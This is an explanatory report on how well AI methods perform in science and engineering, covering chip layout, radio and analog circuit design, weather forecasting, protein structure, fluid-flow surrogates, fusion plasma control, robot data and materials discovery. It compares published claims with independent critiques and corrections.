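The objection about earlier training is serious, because a network without it is a different and probably weaker method. But Google had weakened its own objection when it wrote, in the notes to its public code, that training from scratch had given results comparable to or better than the published ones on a test chip. The San Diego group could reasonably conclude that earlier training wasn't essential.

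*Nature* added a warning to the paper in 2023 while it looked into the complaints. In 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum by the original team. Google also released a network it had trained on earlier chips. Kahng's group tested that network and a stronger version of simulated annealing in an updated assessment published in 2025, and still found no general advantage for AlphaChip.

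Google says it has used AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs, on more blocks each time. For the latest of the three, it reports wires 6.2% shorter on average than in layouts by its human experts. This is good evidence that the layouts work in real chips, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative. Simulated annealing or commercial software might have shortened the wires just as much with the same computing time, and outsiders can't check because Google's chip designs are secret.

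The dispute over the 2021 paper has not deterred investors. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网, reports that the team behind AlphaChip has founded a company, Ricursive, valued at $4 billion after an early funding round. That valuation reflects what investors hope AI will do for chip design, and has little bearing on who was right about the paper.

Critics say Google compared AlphaChip with weak conventional baselines, and Google says the critics undertrained AlphaChip's network. Both complaints are plausible, because people usually spend more effort on the method they know best. A convincing test would let each side tune its own method with the same computing budget, then have someone else apply both to new chip blocks and compare the finished layouts. Until someone does this, we can say that AlphaChip produces usable layouts, but not that it has beaten conventional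 methods.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Engineers normally start with familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines of metal, and adjust their sizes. They have to run a slow simulation of the electromagnetic fields after each change, so they try only a small fraction of the shapes a factory could make.

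Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University lets the metal layer take almost any pattern instead of limiting it to familiar shapes. A neural network trained on simulated examples predicts how much of a signal entering at one point will leave at each of the others, and at which frequencies. The group then uses this network as the surrogate model in a search for good patterns. In later work, the group also used trial-and-error learning to choose the rest of the circuit. According to *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026), a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, now takes about six minutes to produce a structure that is ready to manufacture.

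The group has built and measured some of the designs. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes one of them, a power amplifier for very high radio frequencies. The amplifier works from 30 to 94 gigahertz, an unusually wide range, with a maximum output of 47 to 89 milliwatts and an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. MathWorks, which makes software that engineers use for such work, reports that the group made later chips in a standard commercial process.

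Accounts differ on how these chips compare with human designs. Toohey, summarising an article by Sengupta, writes that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The trade publication Electronics For You reports only that the layouts matched designs by experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed them. An amplifier can trade efficiency for a wider range of frequencies, so the best design depends on what the user needs. Sengupta also told Electronics For You that the AI sometimes produces faulty arrangements, which people still have to catch.

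It isn't obvious how much of the gain comes from machine learning. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) have found novel radio-chip designs with a search algorithm that uses no learned model. In USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), one of them argues that machine learning won't work for their complex designs, because a single component has 10³²⁴ possible layouts and no dataset could be large enough.

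That number is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A flat grid of 1,076 squares, each either metal or empty, has about that many possible layouts, but a learned model doesn't need to see most of them if similar patterns behave in similar ways. The USC group's stronger argument is that its designs have many layers and are slow to simulate, so producing the training data would take decades. Princeton's 2023 model covers simpler, flat structures. Both groups may be right about their own chips. But the USC work suggests that some of the improvement comes from abandoning the familiar shapes, which an ordinary search can also do. The fairest test of Princeton's method would compare it with such a search on the same circuit, using the same computing time.

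### From single circuits to whole chips

Analog circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as sound or the voltage from a sensor. Designing one means choosing the sizes of components that affect one another, so correcting an amplifier's gain may make its power use worse. *SLIC* (Han, 2026) presents a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for training a small language model to choose these sizes. The model proposes a change, a circuit simulator calculates the effect, and the model tries again, up to eight times.

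The model met all four requirements in 87.1% of cases on the kinds of amplifier it had trained on, compared with 38.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model about 190 times as large. Another version of the small model succeeded in 72.6% of cases on arrangements of components that the small model had never seen, or up to 83.2% with 32 tries. The success rate with eight tries was 49.9% when the new arrangements also had to work with a commercial factory's transistors.

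The drop from 87% to 50% shows how much the success rate can fall on unfamiliar designs, even within one narrow field. Both rates were measured in a simulator. The comparison with DeepSeek shows that specialised training can matter more than size, but an experienced engineer would be a tougher baseline. Privacy is part of the model's practical appeal. Zewe (2026) explains in *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster* that the model can run on a laptop, so a company can train it on confidential designs without sending them to an outside AI provider.

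General models can handle larger jobs if they have the right tools. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 use standard design software to develop a 240 to 251 gigahertz transmitter. The AI designed the main parts, including the antenna, with some human help. Detailed simulations predicted that the transmitter would output about 3 to 4 milliwatts while consuming 361 milliwatts. This shows that an agent can carry a difficult design through many steps, but it isn't a measured improvement over a human design.

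Companies also report faster development. 虎嗅网 writes that AI is cutting the usual chip-design time from 18 to 24 months to less than a year, and that OpenAI and Broadcom had a chip called Jalapeño ready for manufacture in about nine months. Some of that speed may come from simpler goals, larger teams or reused parts rather than AI.

Current agents often fail to take a chip from a written specification to a finished layout. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analog design tasks and used independent evaluators to check the results. Qualifying designs came from 25.0% of the digital runs and 35.2% of the analog runs, or about 110 of 396 in total. The successful runs often improved substantially on the baseline designs. In the others, agents made a change at one stage that caused trouble at another, lost a working version while looking for a better one, or failed to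 repair a fault they had already diagnosed. A store like AlphaEvolve's could preserve the working versions, but agents would still need to predict how a change to the circuit affects its physical layout.

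## How far the gains depend on data: weather, proteins, fluid flow and fusion

Programmers and chip designers can use computers to generate as many scored examples as their budget allows. In most other fields, researchers depend on existing measurements. This section compares four technologies with very different supplies of data to give a rough idea of how much the supply matters.

| Target technology | Data for training | Source of the data |
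|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | More than 40 years of worldwide weather | Weather instruments, with a physics model filling the gaps |
| Protein structures | About 170,000 structures | Half a century of laboratory experiments |
| Fluid flow around cars and other products | As many simulations as a company can afford | Conventional simulators |
| Control of fusion plasmas | Experiments that often last only seconds | Research machines, plus simulators |

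If data were all that mattered, weather and proteins should have gained the most from AI and fusion the least.

### Training a forecast on past weather

Weather services have traditionally forecast by simulation, using the equations of physics to calculate how today's weather will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which works for 35 countries, runs one of the best simulators, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). In February 2025, ECMWF began running a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS. This is an unusually good test of AI because the baseline is strong and the same organisation runs both models and keeps checking them.

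Training a learned weather model requires examples of the whole atmosphere, but weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only parts of it. ECMWF fills the gaps by running a short physics forecast and adjusting it to fit the latest observations, and calls the result an analysis. It applied the same procedure to decades of old observations to make ERA5, the archive that most learned weather models use. The training data therefore come partly from a physics model, the kind of model that AI is supposed to improve on.

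Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how they trained the version that ECMWF introduced that year:

1. They gave the network the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, and had it predict the state six hours later.
2. They compared the prediction with ERA5 and adjusted the network to reduce the squared error. ERA5's record from 1979 to 2022 contains about 64,000 six-hour steps, and the network went through them many times.
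3. They then fed the network's predictions back in as inputs, so that it learned to continue from its own imperfect forecasts. They lengthened these chains gradually, from six hours to three days, and used ECMWF's more recent analyses in place of ERA5.

Training took about three days. A ten-day forecast consists of 40 successive steps and takes two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics model, the IFS, for most variables at up to 15 days ahead. For rain, AIFS is up to a day ahead, so its four-day forecast can be about as good as a three-day forecast from the IFS. AIFS is also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) will go, though it tends to underestimate their strength. It has trouble with heavy rain too, and Moldovan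 and colleagues found that it predicted more than 10 millimetres too rarely.

ECMWF (2025) says that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast than the physics-based system. ECMWF gives the same figure for the later ensemble version, which runs over ten times faster than that system and produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather.

Part of that saving comes from AIFS's coarser grid, whose points are 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 for the IFS. If the IFS ran on the coarser grid, it would have about a twelfth as many columns of air to calculate and could take longer time steps, so by a common rule of thumb it would need about a fortieth of the computing. The factor of 1,000 might then be nearer 25. That would still be a large saving, and AIFS would probably be further ahead on accuracy, since a coarser grid usually makes a physics model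 less accurate. But anyone who needs fine local detail still needs the IFS. The energy figure also leaves out the physics-based analysis from which every AIFS forecast starts.

Newer models have closed some of these gaps. *WeatherNext 3* describes a model that Google released in September 2026. It reports hourly forecasts, with surface weather on a grid of 0.1 degrees (about 11 kilometres), and better rain forecasts than earlier global models of either kind. The model now supplies forecasts to Google's search engine and maps, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). ECMWF has also begun to try AI on longer forecasts. Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, announced experimental forecasts for up to six weeks ahead.

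### What happens when the data change

Because AIFS starts every forecast from the physics model's analysis, an improvement to the physics model can make AIFS worse. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS, changing how it handles snow on sea ice and the exchange of heat between ocean and air. The new analysis was better, but it differed from those AIFS was trained on. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when engineers tried the existing AIFS on the new analysis, errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20%.

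The repair needed data from the upgraded physics model, but Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, had only five months of trial output. Finishing the training on those months alone worked badly, because the network either learned too little from them or fitted them too closely. Mixing them with the older analyses removed most of the damage. In the Arctic, though, the new AIFS's temperature errors against the analysis were still up to 30% larger than the old version's had been before the upgrade. Clare and colleagues suspect a shortage of winter examples, since the five months ran from mid-May to September, plus one December. The results were better when checked against thermometer readings, and the ensemble version still generally beat the physics model in the Arctic.

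Someone has to retrain an AI component whenever the systems around it change, and needs enough new data each time.

One way to reduce the dependence is to train models directly on instrument readings. WeatherNext 3 adds satellite images and station readings to the usual analyses, partly because a model trained only on analyses also learns their errors. ECMWF is testing a prototype that uses no analysis at all, either in training or to start a forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the prototype steps through the last 30 hours of observations and can produce a forecast within minutes of new ones arriving. So far it uses only some of the available instruments, and it has to handle gaps and faulty readings that the physics-based procedure would otherwise deal with. If it eventually matches AIFS, forecasters will need the physics model much less. For now, ECMWF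 is still investing in the older approach. According to its *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), the successor to ERA5 will cover more than 75 years, with the first part due in late 2027.

### Removing the hurricanes

Forty years of weather records contain very few of the worst storms. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by deleting strong storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

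They trained 25 copies of a learned weather model called FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, five copies for each of five sets of data:

- everything;
- everything except the moments when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above;
- a set of the same size as the second, from which they had deleted ordinary moments at random and kept the strong storms;
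- everything except strong storms in the North Atlantic;
- everything except strong storms in the western Pacific.

They then had the copies forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. The lower a cyclone's central pressure, the stronger it is, and all 20 fell below 970 hPa. The copies trained on everything and those trained with random deletions did fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The forecasts from the copies trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. When a storm was already very strong at the start of a forecast, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Having less data wasn't the problem, since the copies with random deletions had less data too.

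All three groups were about equally accurate at predicting everyday weather and the storms' paths. A weather service that checked only average accuracy would therefore not have known that one group would forecast a devastating hurricane as a moderate one.

The copies trained without strong storms from a single ocean did much better. They predicted that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 Pacific storms they did about as well as the copies trained on everything. Strong winter storms outside the tropics didn't help at all, even though their pressure can be just as low. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get it from warm, moist air. The model apparently needed examples of the same mechanism, and where they came from mattered less.

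### Records in more recent models

Zhang and colleagues reported a similar weakness in 2026. They found that three AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind compared with ECMWF's physics model, and that the errors grew as records were broken by wider margins. Two studies from October 2026 argue that this result came largely from the kind of forecast Zhang's team tested.

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature in a town is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and that the local record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast 39°C, because the average of the possible outcomes gives the smallest expected error. That forecast is below the record, even if the model has learned that there is a 50% chance of breaking it. An ensemble can forecast 36°C in half its members and 42°C in the rest.

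Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, therefore compared AI ensembles with a physics ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction. This is a tougher baseline, and it reflects the fact that most weather services correct their forecasts before issuing them.

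| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records that occurred for every 100 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 148 |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 97 |

The second column shows how often an ensemble missed a record completely. Correcting the IFS reduced its misses to the level of the AI models, but only by making it forecast far too many records. The AI models missed few records while forecasting about the right number. On a standard score for the predicted probability of a record three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 did 24% better than the uncorrected IFS, and the corrected IFS did 14% better than the uncorrected one.

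Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the record* that the AI ensembles' lead over the IFS grew as temperatures went further past the old heat record, but shrank as winds went further past theirs, particularly in longer forecasts. They also found that in older, single-valued forecasts, the ranking of models could reverse depending on which reconstruction of the weather they treated as the truth.

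The hurricane experiment still suggests that learned models fail on events unlike any in their training data. The averaging problem doesn't explain the failure, because the copies of FourCastNet trained on everything had the same tendency to average and still forecast strong storms. The new results for heat probably differ because a record temperature in London would be an ordinary summer afternoon in Baghdad, so a model trained on the whole world has plenty of examples of similar heat. In the hurricane experiment, the training data included no strong tropical cyclones from anywhere. If so, the heat results resemble the transfer from one ocean to another, and they give little reason to rely on a model's forecast of an event without a counterpart elsewhere.

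Results on real cyclones are similarly mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Position may matter more for evacuations. Google DeepMind says in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

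### Fifty years of protein structures

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had determined. Biologists founded the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of these structures, in 1971 with seven entries, and it had about 170,000 when DeepMind used it. The archive's American operators have estimated that determining a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing the data behind AlphaFold would cost roughly $17 billion. DeepMind's final training run took less than two weeks. AlphaFold was affordable because governments and charities had been paying for the data for decades, mostly for other reasons.

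Still, the archive was not enough by itself. Researchers have tested their prediction methods against each other every two years since 1994, and Hassabis notes that the best scores improved little for a decade, though the archive kept growing. The first AlphaFold raised them in 2018. Over the next two years the archive changed little, but DeepMind redesigned the network and built in knowledge about evolution and the physics of molecules, and the second AlphaFold's predictions were accurate to the width of an atom.

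Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later measured the effect of the amount of data more directly by training versions of OpenFold, their open copy of AlphaFold 2, on small parts of the archive. The network came close to its full accuracy with about 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the usual number, and did about as well as the first AlphaFold with 1,000. A well-designed network can evidently learn from far fewer examples than people had assumed.

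Besides known structures, AlphaFold uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so parts that change together are probably close together. In DeepMind's 2021 *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 2, accuracy dropped considerably for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 added little. Biologists can find hundreds of relatives for a common enzyme but sometimes none for a protein from an obscure virus. The OpenFold models trained on small sets still used related sequences, so their results don't show that a protein model can do without them.

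Later versions of AlphaFold also predict how a protein binds a small molecule such as a drug. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found in 2025 that the accuracy of this type of model fell sharply as the test cases became less similar to the training examples. Drug companies are often most interested in cases unlike the training examples.

### Fluid flow: data from the simulator

To find the drag on a car, engineers usually divide the surrounding air into millions of small cells and repeatedly calculate the pressure and speed in each one until the answer settles. A surrogate model predicts the pressure on the car's surface from its shape in a single pass. Many such surrogates are neural operators, networks that learn to turn a whole input, such as a shape, into a whole field of values.

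Anyone can produce more fluid-flow data by running more simulations, but these take a lot of computing. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published DrivAerNet++, a set of about 8,000 simulated car shapes that took around three million processor-hours to compute, or about 375 processor-hours per car. A company that ran all these simulations itself would have to use its surrogate model in place of more than 8,000 further simulations before it saved any computing. If many companies share the data, as biologists share protein structures, each has to replace far fewer simulations.

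Engineering surrogates are now a sizeable business. *PhysicsX reels in $300M to speed up hardware design with AI* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that investors valued PhysicsX, a London start-up, at $2.4 billion. The company says its software does in seconds what normally takes hours or days. The comparison includes no error figure or named baseline, so readers can't tell how much accuracy is lost for the speed. PhysicsX trains its car models on automatically generated variations of 260 basic designs. These may be less varied than they sound, given how badly the car-body surrogate mentioned earlier did on an unfamiliar sedan.

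Claims like this deserve some suspicion because McGreivy and Hakim found in 2024 that most of the papers they checked used weak baselines, and they saw signs that researchers seldom publish their failures. In the later comparisons that include the computation needed to generate data and train the model, learned solvers still outperform conventional ones when engineers need to run a very demanding simulation thousands of times.

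A surrogate trained only on a simulator's output learns the simulator's mistakes too, so in general it can be faster than the simulator but not more accurate. AI weather models avoid this limit because observations have corrected their training data. AIFS, for example, can learn where the physics model tends to go wrong. This probably explains much of why AI has made weather forecasts more accurate, while in engineering it has mostly made simulation faster.

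Air and water are fluids and ECMWF's forecasts have commercial users, so weather is also an industrial case, and it is the one with the best measurements. Solar-power companies need to know how much sunlight will reach the ground. Moldovan and colleagues report that AIFS was about a day ahead of the physics model in forecasting this in spring 2023, judged against satellite measurements. For the height of ocean waves, which matters to ships, Clare and colleagues report errors around 10% lower than those of the upgraded physics model, also judged against satellite measurements. The evidence for manufactured products is weaker. For example, the 7.4% cut in drag on that sedan comes from a detailed simulation, and a wind tunnel might give a different figure.

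### Fusion: training without a real plasma

A fusion power station would heat hydrogen until its nuclei fuse and release energy. At those temperatures the hydrogen becomes a plasma, an electrically charged gas. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to keep the plasma away from its walls. The plasma can shift in less than a thousandth of a second, so a program has to keep adjusting the magnets.

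The TCV tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, has 19 magnet coils for this purpose, and its experiments last about two seconds. A network that learned by trial and error on the machine itself would need far too many of them. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center describe how they trained one in a simulator instead:

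1. A physicist writes down the plasma's desired shape, position and current, and the program turns these into a score.
2. The network sets the voltages of the coils, and the simulator calculates from the equations of magnetism how the plasma would respond.
3. The network tries again, a very large number of times, and gradually learns which voltages lead to high scores.
4. Between attempts, the program varies properties that nobody knows exactly, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, so that the network doesn't come to depend on one value. It also penalises the network for entering conditions in which the simulator is unreliable.
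5. Engineers load the finished network into the tokamak's control computer, which runs it 10,000 times a second, with no further training.

The networks held plasmas in several shapes on the real machine, and in one test kept the plasma's edge within about a centimetre of its target on average. They also kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once, which nobody had done on TCV before.

For most of the shapes, the networks improved on the baseline by reducing engineering effort. TCV's conventional controllers could already hold many of them, but engineers had to design and tune several controllers for each new arrangement. The first networks had weaknesses, including a persistent error in the plasma's current. In 2023 Brendan Tracey and colleagues reduced that error, improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. Tests on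 TCV supported the simulated results.

The simulator was good enough because the equations for a plasma's overall shape are well known. Many other processes inside a plasma are harder to calculate, so researchers have used records of real experiments instead. One example is the tearing instability, in which the magnetic field inside the plasma breaks and reconnects and can end the experiment. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues trained a network on past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict these instabilities up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A second network used the predictions to avoid the instabilities while keeping the pressure high. However, the data come from one machine, and a larger tokamak may behave differently.

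A new machine has no operating records. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston, announced that before SPARC was finished they would use a fast simulator to look for good ways to run it. If the controllers work when SPARC starts up, that will be better evidence than TCV provided, because TCV's simulator drew on decades of experiments on that machine. Fusion also has problems other than control, such as how long the walls last, which better software won't solve.

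AI therefore helped fusion more than the field's supply of data would suggest. Hassabis's version of the conditions for AI accepts a good simulator in place of data, so it fits this result better than the stricter idea that AI can only learn from a large archive.

### Making up for missing data

Robots that handle objects may be the best example of a real shortage of data. Companies could train language models on text that people had written for other purposes. But few people had a reason to record the joint movements and forces involved in folding a shirt, so robotics researchers have had to produce most of their data themselves. For RT-1, a robot-control model from 2022, a team at Google recorded about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months, or about 20 a day for each robot.

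Simulation is the obvious substitute for real data. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice, varying friction, weight and other properties much as the fusion team later varied its plasma. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time on average, and 20% of the time when the cube was as scrambled as possible. Computers can very accurately calculate how a rigid arm swings, but it is much harder to calculate how fingers slip on plastic. Simulation takes computing time and labour to build the simulator, and it fails where the simulator leaves out something that matters.

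Machines can also collect real data without a person guiding each attempt. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google used up to 14 robot arms to pick objects out of bins for about two months, recording some 800,000 attempts. The system detected automatically whether an arm had picked something up, so nobody had to score the results. Automated chemistry and materials laboratories collect data in the same way. The equipment is expensive, and the method is of little use when a test takes months or when only a person can judge the result.

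Building known physics into a model can be much cheaper. An early version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall. It also predicted more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total, which is impossible because one is part of the other. Moldovan and colleagues added a final step that turns any negative total into zero and calculates the rest like this:

*convective rain = share × total rain, where the share must lie between 0 and 1*

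The new model gained about a day of forecast skill for rain over the previous version. Retraining it without the limit on total rain removed nearly all of that improvement. With the limit, the network can output any negative number for a dry day instead of having to hit exactly zero. It used very negative numbers for the Sahara and numbers closer to zero near the edge of a rainstorm.

The same change did little for heavy rain, which the model still predicts too rarely. A rule that rain can't be negative contains no information about how hard it can fall. More demanding rules are harder to add. For example, Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's winds near the centre of a cyclone didn't balance the pressure as physics requires. But even the copies that forecast strong storms fairly well had this flaw, so missing physics probably wasn't the main reason the others failed. Cunha and colleagues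 recommend combining physics with machine learning for engineering problems with sparse or noisy data, which seems sensible as long as the engineers know which physics is missing.

A fourth option is to start from a general model already trained on other data. In 2023 Google built RT-2 from a model trained on images and text from the web, then trained it further on the robot demonstrations. On objects and settings that weren't in those demonstrations, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. It could pick out a toy dinosaur when someone asked for the extinct animal. But the team acknowledged that it had learned no new movements from the web and could only apply those from the demonstrations to more things. General models are expensive to train, though somebody else has usually paid for that already. They help least with knowledge that nobody has written down or photographed.

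Finally, people can pay for more data, and robotics companies are doing so. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist reported that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of robots and people handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Reed's argument that AI companies will have to gather practice data one activity at a time looks right for robots, though this seems more likely to be expensive than to block progress permanently.

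Money can't buy more records of rare storms. The 20 storms in the hurricane experiment were all the Category 5 cyclones in six years. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, propose making artificial ones. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north across the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes to its starting conditions that would send it into the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. The altered storm followed a similar path to Sandy's, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. They found similar alternatives for four other hurricanes, and suggest using such storms as training data and in emergency planning. However, the artificial storms will share the model's errors. If the model makes winds too weak, the training storms will also have winds that are too weak, and there is no real storm to check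 them against.

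## Do computed designs become working materials and medicines?

Weather services can check a forecast within days, but a computed crystal or medicine takes longer because somebody has to make it, confirm that the product matches the design and then find out whether it is useful. Nearly all of the largest numbers reported in this field are counts of designs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that every study state whether it reached a design, a material that somebody has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

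### How a computer tests whether a crystal is stable

Chips, magnets and battery electrodes depend on inorganic crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. A crystal is useful only if it holds together, so researchers usually start by calculating its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for working out how the electrons in a solid behave.

Atoms tend to settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy, so a new crystal is stable only if its energy is lower than that of any combination of other crystals the same atoms could form. Suppose that two elements, A and B, form two known compounds. Relative to the pure elements, A₃B has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom and AB₃ has −0.60. The atoms in a proposed new crystal, AB, could instead form equal amounts of the two known compounds, with an average energy of −0.50. If AB has an energy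 of −0.55, it counts as stable. At −0.45, it could release energy by splitting into A₃B and AB₃, and chemists would say it lies 0.05 eV per atom above the convex hull, the line that joins the lowest energies on a graph of energy against composition.

Whether a crystal counts as stable depends on which other crystals are known. If somebody later discovers another arrangement of AB with an energy of −0.58, the one at −0.55 will no longer count as stable.

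A crystal can pass this test and still be impossible to make. Its atoms may have to cross a high energy barrier to get into place, or they may get stuck in another structure that forms more easily, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Quantum Materials* (2026) explains. A crystal can also fail the test and still be useful. Diamond has a slightly higher energy than graphite, but it lasts because its atoms can't easily rearrange.

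Temperature causes another problem. The calculation normally assumes absolute zero, but chemists make most of these crystals in hot furnaces, where similar atoms tend to swap places at random. A calculation on a small repeating block gives every atom a fixed position, so the result can be an ordered crystal that looks new when the furnace would produce a random mixture that chemists have known for decades.

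### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

The best-known AI search for stable crystals is Google DeepMind's GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration). In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on about 69,000 materials from a public database. They generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals, used the network to select which ones to test with density functional theory (DFT) calculations, and added the results to the training data. The share of selected candidates that passed the DFT test rose from less than 6% in the first round to more than 80% after six rounds.

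GNoME found 2.2 million crystals with energies below the existing convex hull, the boundary used to judge whether a crystal is stable. Many were unstable relative to other new crystals, so only 381,000 remained on the updated hull. All earlier work had identified 48,000 stable crystals. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), compared the 2.2 million to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

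GNoME was a clear success as a faster way to find crystals that pass a DFT calculation. The evidence about real crystals is weaker. Other laboratories had made 736 of the predicted structures, which shows that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they did so without its help. The 736 also don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other predictions chemists had tried and failed to make.

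Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, searched parts of the list for compounds that were new, believable and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,500 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up 11% of the list. One proposed compound has so much fluorine that some of it sits inside the crystal as separate gas molecules.

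Such entries are easy to delete, but disorder is a harder problem. Cheetham and Seshadri found many compounds in which near-identical metals, such as terbium and samarium, occupied separate positions in the crystal, though in a furnace they would almost certainly mix. The problem also showed up in the symmetry statistics. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which cover about a third of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types among crystals that chemists have recorded lacks a centre of symmetry.

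They then drew ten entries at random and found that each was closely related to something in the existing records. Ten is a small sample, but if a third of the list had been strikingly new, the chance of drawing ten familiar entries would have been less than 2%. They still thought the predicted compositions were credible and the general approach was sound.

The GNoME paper identified 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions, which could make them suitable for solid-state batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that conductivity can conflict with stability. Elements such as tellurium and iodine let lithium move easily, but their compounds tend to break down at the voltages in a battery. Oxygen and fluorine compounds are more stable, but they bind lithium too tightly. A search that ranks candidates by conductivity alone will therefore favour materials that tend to break down in use.

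### The robot laboratory and the old pigment

If computers can propose crystals by the hundred thousand, somebody has to make them faster too. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California does this with robots. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it works:

1. A model trained on about 33,000 published recipes suggests ingredients by analogy with similar materials, and another model suggests a temperature.
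2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, bake them for four hours and grind the product.
3. A machine scans the powder with X-rays, and AI compares the pattern with those of known and predicted crystals.
4. If less than half of the sample is the target, a planning program uses the reactions seen so far to choose different ingredients.

The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. For half of the 36, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly. For 24, the predicted structure was an ordered version of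 a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the sample was ordered.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write in *Author Correction* (*Nature*, January 2026) that they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 compounds, classed four as inconclusive and removed one that had been in the training data. The success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63%.

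The correction doesn't fully settle the dispute, because the two groups count successes differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the sample contains either the ordered crystal or a partly disordered version of it. That is a reasonable test of whether robots can make a compound with a given composition, but it also counts a prediction of a new ordered crystal as correct when the furnace has produced the known disordered one.

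| Step | GNoME | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | More than 1 billion | 432 |
| Passed a first screen | 2.2 million beat the old hull | 146 should survive in air |
| Passed a second screen | 381,000 on the new hull | 57 with ingredients to hand |
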